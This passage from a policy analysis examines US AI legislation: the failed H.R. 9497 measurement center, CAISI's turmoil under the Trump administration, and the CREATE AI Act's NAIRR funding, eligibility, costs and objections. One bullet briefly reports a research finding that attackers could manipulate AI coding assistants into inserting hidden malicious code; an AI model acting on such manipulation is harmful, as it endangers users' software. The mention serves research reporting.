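Foster's opponents had a better case than the one he described. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had argued that Biden's approach to AI would smother American companies with regulation. H.R. 9497 gave the center no regulatory power, but a critic like Cruz could still object to it. Lofgren had said that meaningful governance required measurement first, so an opponent of that governance could fairly see the measurement center as a step toward it. Voluntary standards can also become mandatory in practice over time, if courts or agencies start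 to treat them as the care that any responsible company should take. And a law passed in December would have set part of the new administration's AI policy a few weeks before it took office.

The defense bill passed without the institute, and neither chamber voted on a separate bill. No single objection seems to have decided the matter. The House and Senate texts still differed. The budget office sent its estimate for H.R. 9497 on 18 December, the day the Senate committee formally reported its own version and a week after the House had passed the final defense bill. Leaders who badly wanted the institute in law could have added it without waiting for either document, so the delay explains at most part of the outcome. H.R. 9497 also had little Republican support in the House. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* lists eight Democratic co-sponsors and three Republicans, in a chamber that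 Republicans controlled. Republicans were about to control both chambers, so their leaders had little reason to hurry.

### What happened without one

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but the institute survived because it rested on a Commerce Department decision rather than on the order, as the Center for AI Policy had said. The milder half of the group's warning came true when Lutnick changed the institute's name and emphasis by announcement, without any action by Congress, though he did not close it.

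By early 2026 the administration wanted CAISI written into law. Republicans were now making the coalition's argument for continuity, after a Republican administration had remade the center. At a House hearing that MeriTalk covered, Obernolte said it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, agreed that writing CAISI into law was important, though he wanted it to concentrate on standards.

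The Associated Press reported that the center's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

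Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The center has stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It has still published draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 2027.

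H.R. 9497 probably would not have prevented much of this. Abolishing the center would have required another law or a refusal to fund it, but the bill left the choice of director, the testing and the publishing of results to the executive branch. The White House could still have asked informally for more influence over the staff, as it reportedly has. H.R. 9363 does not permanently settle the center's place in government either, because the substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a possible study of whether to move the center to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency.

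## The CREATE AI Act and the federal role in AI research

The CREATE AI Act, H.R. 5077, would have authorized $430 million a year for the NAIRR from fiscal 2025 through 2030. The committee approved the bill without discussing that sum, minutes before Lucas warned against a "blank check" for the $10 million testing center.

The CREATE AI Act named no sum when Anna Eshoo introduced it in 2023, as DLA Piper pointed out, and neither did the version a Senate committee approved in July 2024. Lofgren added a total of nearly $2.6 billion through her substitute, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024). She told the committee that the bill would "authorize and fund" the resource but gave no amount. She described her changes as clarifications that would give NSF more flexibility, fit the program into existing interagency bodies, and encourage outside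 partnerships and outreach to groups underrepresented in science.

### Who would run it and who could use it

NSF's director would have set up the permanent NAIRR only after judging the pilot a success, and only if Congress provided money. NSF would have held a competition to choose a nongovernmental organization to run the web portal, train users and publish annual reports. A steering subcommittee of federal agencies would have reviewed the budget and measured performance. The original bill had a steering committee and a program office, according to Tech Policy Press' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024). The substitute put the steering body inside an existing interagency committee and left out the program office.

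Researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofits could have applied for access, as could federal agencies and their research centers. Small businesses would have qualified only if they had received federal funding. Lofgren named startups among those who needed access, but a startup funded only by venture capital would have been ineligible unless NSF and the White House science office added a category for it. NSF would have had to provide some access for free and could have charged for more.

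The bill required the resource to include computing (on-site machines and commercial cloud services), datasets, training, test facilities and an interface for querying AI models. Researchers can use such an interface to measure how a model answers. The bill did not require any company to supply a model or let researchers examine a model's internal workings.

NSF would have set minimum cybersecurity rules based on NIST's framework, with stricter tiers where the risks were higher. The bill would have barred anyone working for a "foreign country of concern", such as China or Russia, from the program. It also applied existing research security law, which requires applicants for federal grants to disclose their other funding. The program would have reviewed applications and audited research for problems with ethics, privacy, safety and security. If demand for computing exceeded supply, it could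 have prioritized projects on those subjects.

Bonamici's amendment made five small wording changes, which she called non-substantive. Four were minor, such as one that let NAIRR provide links to datasets as well as access to them. The fifth specified that the federal statistics NSF might offer users included "non-public statistical data". NSF only had to explore that option, so she was right that the change had little immediate effect, but non-public statistics can contain confidential answers from people and businesses.

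### The price of a frontier model

Obernolte argued for the bill on the grounds that universities could not afford to train frontier AI models. According to the transcript that Hendrix published, Obernolte told the committee that the latest version of ChatGPT had cost more than $100 million to train and that the next generation of frontier models would probably cost more than $1 billion. He thought the absence of universities would be a loss because academics publish their methods and other institutions check the results.

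Lofgren was more concerned about access to computing power and data. She said a handful of large companies had most of both, and outsiders needed them to "develop effective guardrails against harm". On her account, this concentration is a safety problem as well as an economic one, because the people best placed to find a model's faults work for the company that sells it.

Developers seldom publish what a training run costs, so this rough estimate uses Obernolte's $1 billion forecast as the current cost, though the true figure may well be higher. NAIRR's full $430 million a year would cover 43% of that run. To train a single model, the program would have to save its entire budget for two years and four months and serve nobody else, and by then the companies would have moved on to newer models. Obernolte said the bill would "fix that problem", but it would not have done so if the problem is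 that universities cannot train frontier models.

The same money could support much more research if it were spread across many projects. If an hour on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for $2.50, $430 million buys 172 million hours, enough to run about 19,600 chips continuously for a year. The National Research Platform (2026), a network that pools equipment from universities and other institutions, lists just over 1,400 graphics chips. If the money were divided evenly among 900 teams, roughly the number of teams and educators the pilot has served, each would get about $480,000 a year, or 22 chips running constantly. That is roughly enough to train a language model with a few billion parameters from scratch. The real share would be smaller, since NAIRR also has to pay for staff, data and training.

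Much useful research fits within such a budget. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes several projects from the pilot:

- Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.
- A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code.
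- Cornell researchers built a simulated environment in which AI systems untie and tie knots, and found that performance fell as the knots grew more complex.
- An agricultural institute is training a specialist model to identify pests and plant diseases from a set of 134 million captioned images.

None of these required training a frontier model. Interpretability and evaluation start from an existing model, and a specialist model can be far smaller than a general one. The budget could not pay for repeating a leading company's training run to check its claims, or for testing how a change in training affects a model at that scale.

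Lofgren's argument is therefore stronger than Obernolte's, because outsiders can study many guardrails without training the largest models. But funding for computing is not enough for interpretability researchers, who also need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The companies with the strongest models usually keep these private, so even a university with unlimited computing time would need their permission. Obernolte's point about openness is also incomplete, since the substitute did not require NAIRR's users to publish their findings.

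### From $430 million to no figure

Eshoo retired at the end of that Congress. Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill on 26 March 2025 as H.R. 2385. According to the Computing Research Association's post *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), the new bill added a section that let the program accept donations from companies and federal agencies, and it authorized no specific amount of funding. Lofgren's substitute had already allowed contributions of computing time and data, so the larger change was that donations would now replace much of the funding.

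The Senate sponsors followed on 29 April 2026 with S. 4441, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026). Much as in the House, they gave different reasons for supporting it. In FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, Todd Young said the country could not cede leadership in AI to China, while Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, did not want a few large companies alone to shape AI research.

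At the June 2026 markup, the committee approved H.R. 2385 29–0 after adopting Obernolte's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (House Science Committee, 2026). It also adopted an amendment from Foushee to make NAIRR's resources work together.

| | House committee, 2024 | Senate bill, 2026 | House committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must act | If the pilot succeeds and money is available | Within a year of enactment | If the pilot succeeds |
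| Oversight | NSF and a new steering subcommittee | Program office inside NSF | NSF, which sets up NAIRR with an existing interagency committee |
| Authorized funding | $430 million a year | No figure | No figure |
| Priority for safety projects | Allowed when computing is scarce | No provision | No provision |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | No citizenship rule | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents only |

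The new House text weakens the connection to Lofgren's argument. It leaves out the aims of promoting safe AI systems and supporting their evaluation, and it leaves out the audits of users' research. It still requires NSF to review NAIRR's resources for ethics, privacy and safety under the rules in a later section, but Obernolte's substitute deleted most of those rules. NSF could still choose to favor safety research.

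CRA attributed the missing figure to the tight federal budget. That was a fair explanation in 2025, but it is less convincing for the 2026 markup, where the committee also approved the NSF AI Education Act, which authorizes $1.055 billion a year by CBO's count. Obernolte also sought a larger authorization for the testing center the same day. The likelier reason is that he and Beyer had presented their bill as needing no large new expenditure, and a figure would have given opponents something to attack.

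LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists the June vote as the bill's latest action and shows 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. Roll Call reported that Obernolte and Trahan's broader AI draft would also write NAIRR into law, so the proposal may still reach the floor as part of a more contentious package.

### NAIRR without a law

NSF has already built much of what the bill describes. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then its director, estimated in May 2024 that the agency could keep the pilot's projects going for "a year, maybe more", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot* (2025). The pilot outlasted that estimate and Trump's repeal of the executive order that called for it. Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

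On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is paying $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The center will do most of the work that the 2024 bill assigned to an operating organization, including the portal, user support and coordination of computing providers.

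The pilot had supported more than 340 projects by the spring of 2025. By September 2026 NSF counted over 800, with more than 25 private partners, and Bruch put the number of research teams and educators at about 900, in all 50 states. These counts show demand and reach but are weak evidence of results. NSF planned an evaluation for fiscal 2026, limited to either the lessons or the early outcomes in one priority area. The House bill would require the director to judge the whole pilot a success before making NAIRR permanent, but that requirement now looks like a formality.

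The $35 million is $7 million a year, less than 2% of what the committee authorized in 2024, but the two sums pay for different things. The operations center connects users to computers that other programs and companies pay for. NSF's announcements give no total annual budget for NAIRR, and such a budget would not include donated computing.

### Objections from outside the committee

One objection to NAIRR is its cost. AAU, an association of research universities, reported that Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026 after rejecting a proposed cut of more than half. At $430 million, NAIRR would take about 5% of that. The White House has asked for a 54.7% cut for fiscal 2027, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). If Congress agreed, NAIRR's share would rise to about 11%.

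CRA, which represents the researchers NAIRR is meant to help, warned that without new appropriations NSF would have to fund NAIRR by taking money from other work. The 2026 House text adds to that worry because it drops the condition that NSF act only if funds are available. The sponsors reply that partners will contribute cloud computing, data and models, so the program can work without "a massive new federal expenditure". That is plausible for a program the size of the pilot, but not for the 2024 plan. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave the pilot one million H100 hours. At $2.50 an hour, that gift is worth $2.5 million, and NAIRR would need 172 such gifts every year to match $430 million.

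A skeptic could also call NAIRR redundant. NSF already plans to spend nearly half a billion dollars on Horizon, an academic supercomputer in Texas, according to The Daily Texan's *NSF awards University nearly half million dollars to contribute to supercomputer project* (2026), whose headline mistakenly says "million." The White House wants another $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two Energy Department laboratories, according to the budget summary *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. Supporters answer that NAIRR is meant to give researchers a single way to access existing machines, and the San Diego center describes its strategy in those terms. This is a good defense of the portal but a weaker one of spending $430 million a year, since the 2024 bill did not divide the money between connecting existing computers and buying new capacity.

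One objection is that NAIRR, which is meant to reduce dependence on a few companies, could end up paying them. The 2024 bill required NAIRR to offer commercial cloud services but did not limit their share of the budget. The House Science Committee recorded that OpenAI, Google and IBM endorsed the bill. NSF defends its partnership with companies by arguing that federal money for risky early research, combined with their tools, achieves more than either could alone. In the pilot, companies have donated resources as well as sold them.

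The 2026 bills authorize no money, so they subsidize the companies less but leave NAIRR more dependent on gifts. A donor can withhold its newest model or stop giving when the publicity fades, which would most hurt researchers looking for faults in that donor's products.
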